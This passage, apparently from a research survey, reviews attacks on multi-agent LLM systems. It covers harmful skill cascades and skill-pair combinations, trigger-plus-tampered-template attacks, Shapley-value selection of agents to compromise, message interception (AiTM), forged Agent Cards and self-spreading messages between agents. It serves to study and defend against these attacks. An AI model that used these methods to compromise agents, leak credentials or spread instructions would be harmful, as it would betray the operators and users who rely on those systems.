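| Model | Average | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 72B | 97.1% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 96.7% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8% | 89.2% | 88.5% | 91.7% |
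| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 86.4% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.6% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.5% | 74.2% | 76.8% | 78.5% |

The overall average success rate is 89.4%, but the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked at least once. The figure therefore measures how reliably a successful cascade can be repeated, including on other models. It doesn't measure the success rate of attempts to build a cascade, which could be much lower.

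The choice of model mattered more than the choice of product, which made a difference of at most six percentage points for any model. Each company's smaller model did worse than its larger one, whereas in Skill-Inject the small Haiku 4.5 had resisted best. One possible reason is that a cascade contains no openly harmful instruction to refuse. To stop it, a model would have to notice that something important has gone missing, which may take more ability.

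Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the attacks needed all their parts. In cascades of three skills, restoring the original version of one skill lowered the success rate to between 13% and 18%, and restoring two lowered it to single digits. Most of the harm therefore depended on the combination. In causal cascades, restoring the first skill helped most because the later ones relied on its output. An operator who gets the skills for a sensitive task from different publishers might break many cascades in the same way, as long as the attacker doesn't control all the publishers.

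Existing scanners and runtime monitors missed most of these attacks. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried a scanner that checks skills as a group. A language model summarises what each skill does and under what conditions, then links the summaries and constructs a situation in which the combined behaviour would be unsafe. The scanner reduced the share of causal cascades that passed inspection by more than 30 percentage points. The reduction was smaller for compositional cascades and smallest for hybrids.

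### Harmless skills that combine badly

An attacker may not need to edit any skills. One public skill might load settings, including passwords, from a file, and another might send whatever data it receives to a web address. Both are useful and not malicious, but an agent that passes the first skill's output to the second can leak the passwords.

*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why checking two skills separately doesn't show that they are safe together. The paper represents a skill as a set of capabilities and counts every order in which an agent could use some or all of them. A skill with two capabilities allows four sequences: either capability alone, or both in either order. Two such skills together have four capabilities and allow 64 sequences. Checking the skills separately covers only eight of these, because the other 56 use capabilities from both skills.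 Most of the 56 may be harmless or pointless, but the separate checks give no information about them.

Zhou and colleagues' method, CRIME, splits the capabilities required for a harmful goal into two sets and looks for a pair of skills that together cover both sets, though neither does alone. If the pair doesn't produce the harm, CRIME can revise the instructions of one or both skills for up to five rounds, as long as each still passes a separate check. Zhou and colleagues searched 4,000 skills from two registries, ClawHub and SkillHub. They tested 70 pairs in OpenClaw for each of eight goals, such as stealing credentials or installing a backdoor.

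| Version of the pair | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither skill changed | 27.9% | 9.7% |
| Only skill B revised | 37.9% | 14.4% |
| Only skill A revised | 47.1% | 19.3% |
| Both skills revised | 73.8% | 32.1% |

These rates come from requests that contained information to help the agent connect the two skills. In a separate comparison with ordinary requests, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with unchanged pairs and 52.3% when CRIME revised both skills. The attacker in this study also chooses the skills and writes the request, which fits a dishonest user of a shared agent better than a stranger who only publishes a skill.

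Much of CRIME's success comes from how it chooses skill pairs. When Zhou and colleagues picked unchanged pairs at random and used ordinary requests, 3.1% produced the harmful outcome. Picking skills whose descriptions resembled the goal raised this to 7.1%, still well below CRIME's 17.0%, because these skills often duplicated one part of the attack and left another undone. The random-pair result also suggests that harmless skills may occasionally combine badly by accident, although 3.1% is only about 17 of 560 pairs.

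Most of the pairs CRIME selected didn't work until it revised them, even though each pair had every capability the attack required. A tester who only compares lists of capabilities will therefore flag many pairs that aren't dangerous. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), a study of skill pairs on ClawHub, treats the number of pairs found this way as an upper limit. It has people review the candidates and separately tests whether an agent shown two skills starts using its tools towards the forbidden goal.

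### A trigger in the request and a template at an agent

The parts of an attack can also come from different sources. Suppose the FileManager from the price-list example comes from an outside company and wraps every task it receives in a hidden template of standing instructions. Someone has tampered with this template so that tasks containing a certain reference code, which looks like an ordinary order number, skip the usual checks. The attack works only if a user's request contains the code and that part of the request reaches the FileManager.

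Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested attacks of this kind in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. An orchestrator divides each request into segments and sends them to other agents, one of which has a tampered template. The attacker controls the user's request and the template but can't change the orchestrator or any model. Arif and colleagues ran the attack under four conditions to check that it needs both parts. The table gives results for two models at the strongest setting of the routing bias, explained below.

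| Condition | GPT-5-mini | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger, clean template | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger, clean template | 5% | 4% |
| No trigger, tampered template | 3% | 3% |
| Trigger and tampered template | 73% | 69% |

A tester who tried only one part at a time would have concluded that the system was almost completely safe.

The attack can work only if the segment with the trigger reaches the tampered agent. Arif and colleagues simulate the routing with a simple rule. If a segment concerns a user's account, its probability of going to the tampered agent is

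P(route) = α + ρ × k, up to a maximum of 1

where α is the usual probability for such segments, k is 1 if the segment contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the routing bias, or how much the trigger raises the probability. Segments on other subjects don't go to the tampered agent. For example, if α is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4, an account-related segment has a 20% chance of reaching the tampered agent without the trigger and a 60% chance with it. If the template then works four times out of five, the attack succeeds in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of attempts.

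The attacker can improve the odds by choosing which segment carries the trigger and where the template's added text goes. The method also adjusts ρ, a setting of the simulated router that Arif and colleagues argue represents wording that happens to attract a router's attention. A real attacker would have to find wording with that effect. With ρ at 0, the success rate was 22% on GPT-5-mini and 19% on Llama 4 Scout, which may be closer to what an attacker without influence over the routing could achieve.

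The main tests used three smaller models and three topologies: a star, a chain and a directed acyclic graph, in which links run one way and never form a loop. The table shows the success rate with both parts present, before any optimisation and after the attacker optimised the routing bias and the trigger's position.

| Model | Star | Chain | Acyclic graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 20% → 60% | 10% → 30% | 40% → 40% |
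| Mistral 7B | 40% → 40% | 40% → 100% | 10% → 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% → 60% | 40% → 60% | 40% → 80% |

No topology was consistently the safest. For Mistral 7B, the acyclic graph had the lowest rate before optimisation, and the chain had the highest rate afterwards. When the attacker also optimised the position of the template's text, the average over the three topologies reached 60% to 65%, up from 23% to 33% without optimisation.

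In some of the optimised set-ups, the tampered template worked without the trigger in 40% or 50% of runs, although the paper describes success with only one of the two parts as near zero. In those set-ups, testing the agent alone would have had a fair chance of exposing the attack.

An attack counted as successful if the tampered agent's output included a reserved marker word, so the tests caused no real harm. On GPT-5-mini, a list of permitted tools lowered the success rate only from 73% to 62%, and giving each agent only the segment it needed lowered it to 58%. Printing a word doesn't require a tool, so the tool list might do much more against an attack that tries to delete files.

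Other attacks are split among several agents. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Shadows*, divided an attack among the tools of different agents and reported success rates of 95% to 100% on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes this as the first known attack to spread executable code across the agents of such a system. The attacker needs extensive access, including the ability to alter tools, write the request and read the agents' memories afterwards.

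### Two dishonest agents among several honest ones

Companies often require two departments to approve a payment so one dishonest employee can't make it alone. Developers can build multi-agent systems on the same principle. Xu and colleagues did so in MABench, the benchmark they built to test their attack method MAStrike. It covers a bank's customer service, a software company and a sales department. Two groups of agents check each request from different angles before a third group acts on it.

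In one attack, the sales system receives a request for a $192,000 refund. The attacker has compromised two of the system's agents. The agent that reviews past payments finds only $153,600 but reports that the full refund is eligible. The agent that checks financial policy says that the refund is within the limits and needs no further approval. The remaining agents, which are honest, confirm that the customer exists and that the requester is responsible for the account, then issue the refund and send a confirmation email. The honest agents do their jobs correctly, but none of them is assigned to compare the refund with the payment history.

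Honest agents sometimes notice a problem. In an attack on the bank, someone requests a password reset from an unfamiliar device. One compromised agent confirms the customer's identity, and another says the device is trustworthy. An honest agent warns that recent account activity looks risky, but the system resets the password anyway. Adding more checking agents would not have helped much unless a single warning could stop the reset.

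### Shapley values and interactions

An attacker who can compromise only two agents has to choose which two. To make this choice, Xu and colleagues use the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing the result of a joint effort among the participants. They define the value v(G) of a group of compromised agents G as the group's attack success rate on a given task.

An agent's contribution depends on which others the attacker has already compromised. A dishonest policy checker may achieve nothing alone but be decisive once the payment reviewer is dishonest too. The Shapley value averages the agent's contribution over all the groups it could join:

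φᵢ = sum over all groups G without i of [ |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(G ∪ {i}) − v(G) ]

Here n is the number of agents the attacker could compromise, and |G| is the size of the group G. The second bracket is the increase in the success rate when agent i joins G. The first bracket weights this increase by the chance that exactly the members of G come before i if the attacker compromises all n agents in a random order.

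Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C. Compromising A alone or B alone works 10% of the time, and compromising A and B together works 60% of the time. C never succeeds alone and adds nothing to any group. With three agents, the weight is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two. The calculation for A is:

| A joins | Success rate before | Success rate after | Increase | Weight | Product |
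|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.033 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 0.083 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/6 | 0.017 |
| B and C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.167 |

The products add up to 0.3, which is A's value. B's value is also 0.3, because A and B are interchangeable in this example, and C's is 0. The three values add up to 0.6, the success rate when the attacker compromises A, B and C.

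A value of 0.3 doesn't show whether an agent works well alone or only with a partner. If A and B each succeeded 30% of the time alone and 60% together, their Shapley values would also be 0.3. The pairwise interaction index distinguishes the two cases:

Iᵢⱼ = sum over all groups G without i and j of [ |G|! (n − |G| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(G ∪ {i, j}) − v(G ∪ {i}) − v(G ∪ {j}) + v(G) ]

The second bracket takes what the two agents add to G jointly and subtracts what each adds alone. In the original example, G can be empty or contain only C, and each case has a weight of 1/2. The bracket is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.4 in both cases, so the interaction between A and B is 0.4. In the variant where A and B each work 30% of the time alone, the interaction is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0 = 0. A negative interaction means that two compromised agents achieve less together than the sum of their separate effects,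 perhaps because they do the same job or contradict each other.

MAStrike chooses the group with the highest total of Shapley values and pairwise interactions. A and B score 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0, while A and C score only 0.3. These scores are useful only for ranking groups, not for predicting success rates, because the total for A and B counts their cooperation twice, once in their Shapley values and again in the pairwise interaction.

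### The same calculation for skills and messages

The formulas apply to anything an attacker can combine. *SkillFuzz* (2026), a method for finding unexpected behaviour in combinations of skills, represents the installed skills as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each active skill. If v is the attack success rate for such a row, the interaction index measures how much two skills together add to that rate beyond what they add separately.

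With only two parts, the index reduces to one subtraction:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

Arif and colleagues tested these four conditions. For GPT-5-mini, the interaction between the trigger and the template is 0.73 − 0.05 − 0.03 + 0 = 0.65, so nearly all of the attack's success comes from combining the two.

The calculation also shows whether CRIME's revisions to two skills reinforce each other. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the unchanged pair had a success rate of 27.9%. Revising only skill A added 19.2 percentage points, and revising only skill B added 10.0. If these effects were additive, revising both would have raised the rate to 57.1%. The measured rate was 73.8%, so the interaction is 16.7 points. The comparison is approximate because CRIME searched for new revisions in each case.

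Testing skills in pairs can miss an attack that needs three. For example, a cascade might succeed 90% of the time with all three modified skills, 15% with any two, 5% with any one and never with none. If the third skill is in its original form, the interaction between the other two is 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0 = 0.05, which looks negligible. A tester who never installed all three modified skills together would see only this value. When the third skill is also modified, the interaction is 0.90 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.65. The full index averages the two values, giving 0.35.

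### How well MAStrike works

To estimate v, Xu and colleagues replaced the outputs of the chosen agents with hostile ones and recorded how often the system carried out the forbidden action. The bank has six agents that an attacker could compromise, which makes 64 possible groups, so they could test every group. The other two systems have too many agents for this, so the researchers tested a sample of mostly small groups. For a new attack, MAStrike estimates the values from ones it has already measured on similar tasks.

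Once MAStrike has chosen which agents to compromise, a red-teaming agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the manipulations for all of them together, so that the agents' stories agree, and revises the manipulations if an attempt fails. Xu and colleagues developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, then ran the finished versions unchanged on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared MAStrike with four earlier methods, allowing every method to compromise up to two agents.

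| Method | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAStrike | 55.6% | 51.0% | 61.8% |
| AutoTransform | 1.0% | 19.4% | 1.0% |
| TAMAS | 2.3% | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| GCA | 2.8% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| AiTM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The earlier methods almost never worked on GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, though three of them had some success on Gemini. Part of MAStrike's advantage on Opus 4.7 comes from retries, because it could try up to three times per case while TAMAS, GCA and AutoTransform ran once. But AiTM also had up to three tries and never succeeded there, so retries alone don't explain the advantage. AiTM's zeros on GPT-5.5 and Gemini are weak evidence that it fails on those models, because the tests reused attacks that had already failed on Opus 4.7.

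MAStrike's success rate also varied with the type of business. Averaged over the kinds of attack in each, it was 75% to 89% in the software company, 47% to 76% in the bank and 17% to 29% in the sales department. The sales figures may be low partly because the systems also failed many legitimate tasks there.

The published rates assume an attacker who knows the system's structure, can read all its messages, and already controls two agents of their choice. For an outsider, taking over those two agents could be the hardest part. If an outsider had a 10% chance of compromising each one, independently of the other, the chance of compromising both would be 1%. An attack that then worked 60% of the time would succeed in 0.6% of attempts. The published rates would apply more directly if one dishonest company supplied both agents.

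### Few agents matter, and they change with the task

In each of the three businesses, a few agents had high Shapley values and most had values near zero. The important agents differed between tasks. The bank's agent for retrieving transactions was critical for attacks on payments but mattered little for other attacks. An operator who protected only the agents that mattered most in payment attacks could leave password resets exposed.

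The pairs that worked well together also changed with the task, and two important agents did not always make a good pair. In an attack to leak personal data from the software company, the data engineer and the agent that kept systems running both had high Shapley values, but the interaction between them was weak.

Compromising more agents did not always help the attacker. MAStrike's success rate rose steadily with the number of compromised agents, but the rates of the earlier methods sometimes fell. Xu and colleagues attribute the drops to compromised agents contradicting each other in their messages, which the honest agents could detect. An operator can make such contradictions more likely by having agents check a request against separate records. In the refund attack, an honest agent with its own access to the payment history could have seen that the customer had paid less than the refund.

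## How network shape and an agent's position change the damage

If a few agents matter far more than the rest, an operator might try to connect the agents so that corrupting any one of them does little harm. Several groups have compared topologies for this purpose. Two found that star networks were among the most vulnerable, but results conflict for dense networks, where nearly every agent receives messages from every other. Much of the disagreement comes from where each group placed its attacker and what it counted as damage.

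### How a false claim spreads

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied six GPT-4o-mini agents that answer the same questions. One is an attacker that gives wrong answers and argues for them. Each agent first answers alone, then in nine further rounds reads its neighbours' answers and reasons and answers again. The agents judged 153 factual statements and answered 127 common-sense questions and 113 maths problems. The table shows the accuracy of the five honest agents in the first and last rounds.

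| Topology | Facts | Common sense | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% → 84.2% | 64.9% → 65.4% | 86.6% → 83.7% |
| Ring | 93.9% → 78.2% | 63.9% → 61.4% | 87.1% → 83.9% |
| Binary tree | 93.9% → 75.0% | 63.2% → 57.5% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| Star | 95.0% → 66.8% | 64.1% → 53.5% | 86.7% → 84.8% |
| Fully connected | 94.1% → 80.4% | 63.6% → 58.3% | 87.1% → 85.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a 29.7% fall in performance in a star network, comes from the factual statements. That percentage is relative to the starting accuracy, and the absolute fall was 28.2 percentage points. On the maths problems, the same star lost only about two points and finished with slightly higher accuracy than the chain. An agent that can work out an answer itself probably has less reason to accept another agent's.

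Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected systems are more vulnerable, but their table only partly supports this. The fully connected network has the most links, yet it came second on facts and first on maths.

The attacker's position may explain more of the difference in damage than the number of links does. The paper gives a centrality score for the attacker, which is high for an agent with many well-connected neighbours. The score is 0.232 in the chain, 0.512 in the tree and 0.544 in the star, which matches an attacker at the end of the chain, the top of the tree and the centre of the star. If so, the attacker had one neighbour in the chain and five in the star, and the comparison mixes the effect of topology with the effect of position. An attacker at an outer node of the star might have done much less harm.

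The star also seems to have had extra links. Its published efficiency, the average of 1/distance over all pairs of agents, is 0.833. A pure star of six agents has five pairs one hop apart and ten pairs two hops apart, so its efficiency is (5 × 1 + 10 × ½) / 15 = 0.667. Adding links that join the five outer agents in a ring raises the efficiency to (10 × 1 + 5 × ½) / 15 = 0.833.

In that star arrangement, each outer agent receives messages from the attacker and two honest neighbours, so a third of its incoming messages are hostile. In the fully connected network, each honest agent hears from the attacker and four honest agents, so the share is a fifth. Averaged over the honest agents, the share is also a fifth in the ring, about a sixth in the tree and a tenth in the chain. Ranking the networks by this share correctly places the chain as the safest on facts and the star as the most exposed.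 It underestimates the tree's exposure, perhaps because the agents at the bottom of a tree hear from only one other agent and receive no competing view once the attacker has persuaded it.

Dense connection stops being an advantage when there are more attackers. With five attackers and one honest agent, the fully connected network's accuracy on the maths problems fell to 44.25%, from 89.38% with no attackers. The honest agent received messages only from attackers. The chain, where an agent receives messages from at most two others, had the highest accuracy at five of the six attacker counts Yu and colleagues tried. Adding honest agents helped only a little, and in the star, going from seven to nine honest agents lowered accuracy on facts from 74.9% to 71.1%.

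Topology hardly mattered when the attacker spread something the models recognised as objectionable. When the attacker argued for prejudiced statements, the honest agents identified them as biased at least 99.8% of the time in the last round, in every topology. In another test, five jailbroken agents surrounded one normal agent, and all six ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The normal agent's output scored 0.097 for toxicity, compared with an average of 0.920 for the attackers.

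### Faulty workers and faulty managers

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found a different ranking. They took six existing systems and made one agent in each produce subtle mistakes, either by rewriting its profile or altering its messages. The tasks were coding, maths, translation and judging texts, and the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where work passes in one direction, by 10.5% in flat ones, where agents discuss as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchies. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchies, of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, so the ranking is more dependable than the exact figures.

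Two systems represented each structure, and the systems differ in much more than how their agents are linked. Camel, one of the flat systems, has only two agents, so no third agent can settle a disagreement. MAD, one of the hierarchies, has two debaters and a judge. The faulty agent was a debater, so the judge could still choose the other debater's answer. This is evidence that a sound judge can limit the damage from a faulty worker, but it doesn't show what happens when the judge is faulty.

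A smaller test suggests that a faulty agent does more damage at the top. On coding problems, Camel scored 25.3 with a faulty instruction-giving agent and 29.3 with a faulty instruction-following agent. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer.

Checking made a bigger difference than these changes of position. Self-collaboration, a linear system, scored 76.2 on coding without faults and 43.3 after Huang and colleagues rewrote one agent's profile to make it faulty. They then told the agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector that reviewed every message, which brought the score back to 75.0. However, the faulty agent did not know about the inspector, and a deliberate attacker might write messages to get past it.

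### How one command travels

Unlike a false claim, which does damage by persuading many agents, an instruction to delete a file has to reach only one. Liang and colleagues measured this kind of attack with TOMA, which routes an instruction from an exposed agent to a privileged one. The table gives the average success rate for each topology, with the range over three frameworks and three models in brackets.

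| Topology | Irrelevant but harmless action | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 67% (56–78%) | 61% (48–72%) |
| Tree | 65% (56–78%) | 57% (46–68%) |
| Ring | 61% (50–70%) | 53% (42–66%) |
| Chain | 59% (46–70%) | 49% (40–62%) |
| Mesh | 55% (42–66%) | 48% (42–56%) |

Liang and colleagues attribute the order to how well the instruction survives as agents pass it along. In stars and trees, a well-connected hub passes it on with little loss. In a chain, each extra agent may reword or drop it, and in a mesh it competes with other messages. Switching from a star to a mesh lowered the average by about 13 percentage points for either goal. Switching from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-4o lowered it by slightly more.

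A hub relays only some of the attacks sent through it. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested attacks that have to pass through a coordinator to reach a particular sub-agent. Prompts from PAIR and TAP, two older automated methods for attacking single models, reached the intended sub-agent no more than 30% of the time in most cases. A method that first learned how to steer the coordinator consistently reached it. A hub may therefore stop an attack written for a single model but pass on one that looks like ordinary work for the target, as TOMA's text does.

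*MASTER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a third kind of damage, in which agents take on malicious roles and produce harmful text. The attack first gets the agents to describe themselves and their neighbours. It then gives them harmful traits suited to the system's field, such as healthcare or finance, and activates those traits with a task. Each system had five agents and ran for eight rounds. The attack's average success rate was highest in hierarchies, second highest in fully connected networks and lowest in chains.

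A language model chose each system's topology and roles to suit its description, so the two varied together. If hierarchies more often handled data management, the easiest domain to attack, they would look more vulnerable for that reason alone. The attack still succeeded 96.4% of the time without knowledge of the graph, but a score for harmful cooperation between agents fell from 87.2 to 41.0.

### When extra links filter and when they repeat

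These results can be reconciled to some extent by asking what each study counted:

| Study | What counts as damage | Most exposed | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, facts | Wrong answers from honest agents | Star | Chain |
| Huang and colleagues | A worse final result | Linear | Hierarchy |
| Liang and colleagues | The target carries out an instruction | Star | Mesh |
| Zhu, Zhang and colleagues | Harmful text from the agents | Hierarchy | Chain |

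Hierarchies did best in Huang and colleagues' study and worst in MASTER, which measured harm differently. Huang and colleagues measured whether the final answer was still correct, and a judge can protect that answer by discarding a bad draft. MASTER counts the bad draft itself as harm, even if a judge later rejects it.

Extra links can help for a similar reason if they bring independent information. Suppose the Planner from the price-list example follows the majority of five reports, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, at least three reports are wrong only 5.8% of the time. If all five repeat the same web page, they are wrong together 20% of the time, so the extra four reports don't help, even though the number of links is the same.

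Tests of accidental faults show the same limit. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 29,000 runs in which messages between agents were lost, delayed or damaged. Flat systems completed 53.0% of tasks, while sequential systems completed 3.3% and hierarchical ones 3.2%. Nearly all of the difference arose at the stage where agents hand evidence to the one that checks or decides. When a message failed to arrive there, the flat system's success rate was more than 66 percentage points higher, but for faults at earlier stages the gap was under one point. Flat systems recovered because another route still carried the evidence, and recovery failed when the same fault hit every route.

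This result ranks hierarchies lowest, whereas Huang and colleagues ranked them highest. A faulty debater still leaves the judge another answer to choose, but a missing message may leave the deciding agent with no evidence. Neither study included an attacker who picks the weakest link. A random fault rarely hits every copy of a message, but an attacker who can edit the original source changes all the copies at once.

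Differences between models explain some of the remaining disagreement. In MASTER, topology made little difference with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro but a large difference with Llama 3 70B. The models' ranking also depends on the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most resistant of MASTER's eight models, with an attack success rate of 28.2% in the last round, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99.9%. But against TOMA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the easiest of three models to exploit. MASTER asks agents to behave maliciously, which safety training teaches models to refuse, whereas TOMA's text resembles an ordinary work instruction.

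### Altering what one agent hears

Agent-in-the-Middle (AiTM) gives a clearer view of position, because the attacker changes nothing except the messages that one agent receives. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, assume an attacker who has broken into the connection to that agent. The attacker knows the task but not the topology or the models. The attack repeats four steps:

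1. A separate language model intercepts the messages on their way to the victim.
2. It compares them with its own earlier instructions and judges how much progress it has made towards the attacker's goal.
3. It writes a new instruction that fits the victim's role and sends it to the victim.
4. The victim replies to the other agents, which have no sign that anything is wrong.

The other agents keep their original prompts, tools and models. If the attack works, the victim spreads the harm in its normal messages.

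The tests covered a chain of three agents, a tree with two parents and four children, a fully connected group of three, and a group of four with random links. One goal of the attacks was to change the output in a specific way, either by giving a wrong letter in a multiple-choice answer or by adding a function that scans the user's file names. The other was to make the system refuse to help. With GPT-4o, success rates ranged from 40.7% to 99.3% across all tasks and both frameworks (AutoGen and Camel). The table shows some of the AutoGen results.

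| Goal and task | Chain | Tree | Fully connected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter, biology questions | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Added function, coding | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Refusal, biology questions | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Refusal, coding | 86.5% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 84.9% |

For the wrong letters, the chain was by far the weakest structure, although it had been the safest in *NetSafe*. The attacker's position explains this well. *NetSafe*'s attacker apparently sat at the end of the chain, while the AiTM victim is the middle agent of three. The last agent gives the final answer, and it learns about the discussion only through the victim.

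Changing which agent was attacked had as large an effect as changing the structure. In the fully connected group, altering the second speaker's messages produced wrong letters 43.9% of the time, and altering the third speaker's did so 95.3% of the time. In the tree, moving the attack from a child to a parent raised the rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. Other agents have less opportunity to correct an agent that speaks late or summarises for others.

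The attack also worked better when the intercepting model wrote more persuasively. With weak arguments and no claim to expertise, the rate for a child in the tree was 19.5%, compared with 40.7% for the strongest version.

An agent's role can limit how useful its position is to an attacker, as tests on two software-development systems show. In MetaGPT, AiTM added the unwanted function in 75.7% to 100% of cases, whichever of four agents it targeted. In ChatDev, it succeeded in 60.1% to 69.3% of cases through the programmer and 45.4% to 55.9% through the chief technology officer, but never through the chief executive or the chief product officer. He, Lin and colleagues point out that ChatDev prescribes a goal and an output for each phase of work. The chief executive and chief product officer take no part in the coding phase.

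### Why AiTM later failed

In June 2026, Xu and colleagues used AiTM as a baseline for their attack, MAStrike, and AiTM failed almost entirely on Claude Opus 4.7. They suggest that uncoordinated changes achieve little in hierarchical systems and that AiTM is weak against stronger models. Both explanations fit earlier results from He, Lin and colleagues. They found that a more capable model in the system resisted the attack better, and their scores of zero in ChatDev came from tests with GPT-4o.

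The newer test also set a harder goal. In the 2025 test, AiTM succeeded if the system gave a certain answer, added a function or refused to help. In the 2026 test, an attack succeeded only if it got a three-layer system to misuse a restricted tool. AiTM was designed to influence one victim, so it cannot make two corrupted agents give consistent accounts.

The model alone can't explain AiTM's failure, because MAStrike, which coordinates the agents it corrupts, often succeeded on the same model. The model, goal and structure all changed between the two AiTM tests, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Running the original multiple-choice and coding tests on Opus 4.7 would isolate the effect of the model. The result shows that AiTM's 2025 rates don't carry over to harder tasks on newer systems, but it provides little evidence about whether altered messages in general are harmless.

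### Gaining a position by advertising false skills

An attacker doesn't need to intercept messages if an orchestrator sends work straight to the attacker's agent. In the Agent2Agent protocol, an orchestrator can choose agents by what their Agent Cards advertise. Suppose a company's orchestrator needs an agent to review supplier contracts. Two honest agents list "document analysis", while the attacker's agent lists contract review in the exact terms the orchestrator is looking for. If the orchestrator chooses the attacker's agent, the attacker can read the contracts and send back a false report. Because the orchestrator is at the centre of a star network, the report can then reach every other agent.

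*We Have All the Cards* (2026) sorts such manipulations by how they affect the choice:

- The card's wording makes the agent look preferable to its competitors, without any change in what the agent can do.
- The card contains instructions that try to override the orchestrator's reasoning.
- The card presents malicious or unauthorised functions as legitimate skills, or combines skill entries in a way that misleads the orchestrator about the agent's purpose.
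- The card gives a false service address, so that the work goes somewhere the orchestrator didn't intend.

The attacker may also imitate an agent that people trust. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) describes a forged card on a web domain whose name resembles a real one. A client that trusts the card may send sensitive tasks to the attacker's server.

The taxonomy and the forged-card scenario describe what an attacker could do, but they don't record incidents or give a success rate. The closest measurement comes from Arif and colleagues' simulated router, where a stronger routing bias made their attack much more successful. That bias came from a trigger in the user's request, so the result doesn't show how easily a false card would attract work. A direct test would offer an orchestrator several competing cards, change the wording of one, and count how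 often the orchestrator picks that card.

An operator can restrict the orchestrator to a fixed list of approved agents and addresses. This would keep out unapproved agents and look-alike domains, but an approved agent could still exaggerate its skills to attract more work. Testing each agent on a few tasks with known answers before giving it real work would expose one that can't do what its card claims, but not one that does the work properly and also copies the contracts.

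## Attacks that spread by themselves through networks of agents

In the systems described so far, one organisation usually runs all the agents, and an attacker can plan a path through a fixed graph. Agents that belong to different people have now begun to communicate on forums, in group chats and through direct messages. Nobody designs the graph of such a network, and a new edge forms whenever one agent writes to another, so an attacker can't plan a full route in advance. The attacker can instead send a message that gets each recipient to pass it on, and let the agents choose the route.

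A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, usually through a software flaw. A self-spreading message can copy itself from agent to agent without such a flaw, as long as the agents do what other agents ask.

### What a message needs in order to spread

Suppose a message asks someone's personal assistant agent to send its owner's bank balance to a stranger and then forward the request to another agent. It can spread only under three conditions:

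- The agent follows requests from its peers. If it refuses, this branch of the spread ends, although the sender may try another agent.
- The agent has a tool or skill for sending messages. Without one, the message might still get the agent to harm its owner, for example by deleting files, but no copy gets out. An operator has to count every outlet here, because a forum post or a shared file can carry the text as well as a direct message can.
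- The agent can find new recipients, for example in a directory. Otherwise it can write only to agents it already knows, and the message circulates among them until it runs out of new victims. A group chat can replace a directory, because new agents reveal themselves by joining.

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows how fast such a message spreads. Let R be the average number of other agents that each infected agent infects. If an infected agent contacts c others per cycle, each contact succeeds with probability p, and the agent stays infected for d cycles, then

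R = c × p × d

An attack that starts from one agent causes about Rⁿ new infections in the nth generation. If R is 2, the tenth generation has 1,024. If R is 0.8, it has about 0.1, and the whole outbreak reaches five agents on average, including the first. The attack therefore dies out when R stays below 1, though it may infect several agents first.

Growth also slows as the infection spreads, because more messages go to agents that already have it. When R is 2 and half the agents are infected, each infected agent infects only about one more. The number of infected agents grows exponentially at first and then levels off, a pattern called logistic growth.

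### The first demonstrations

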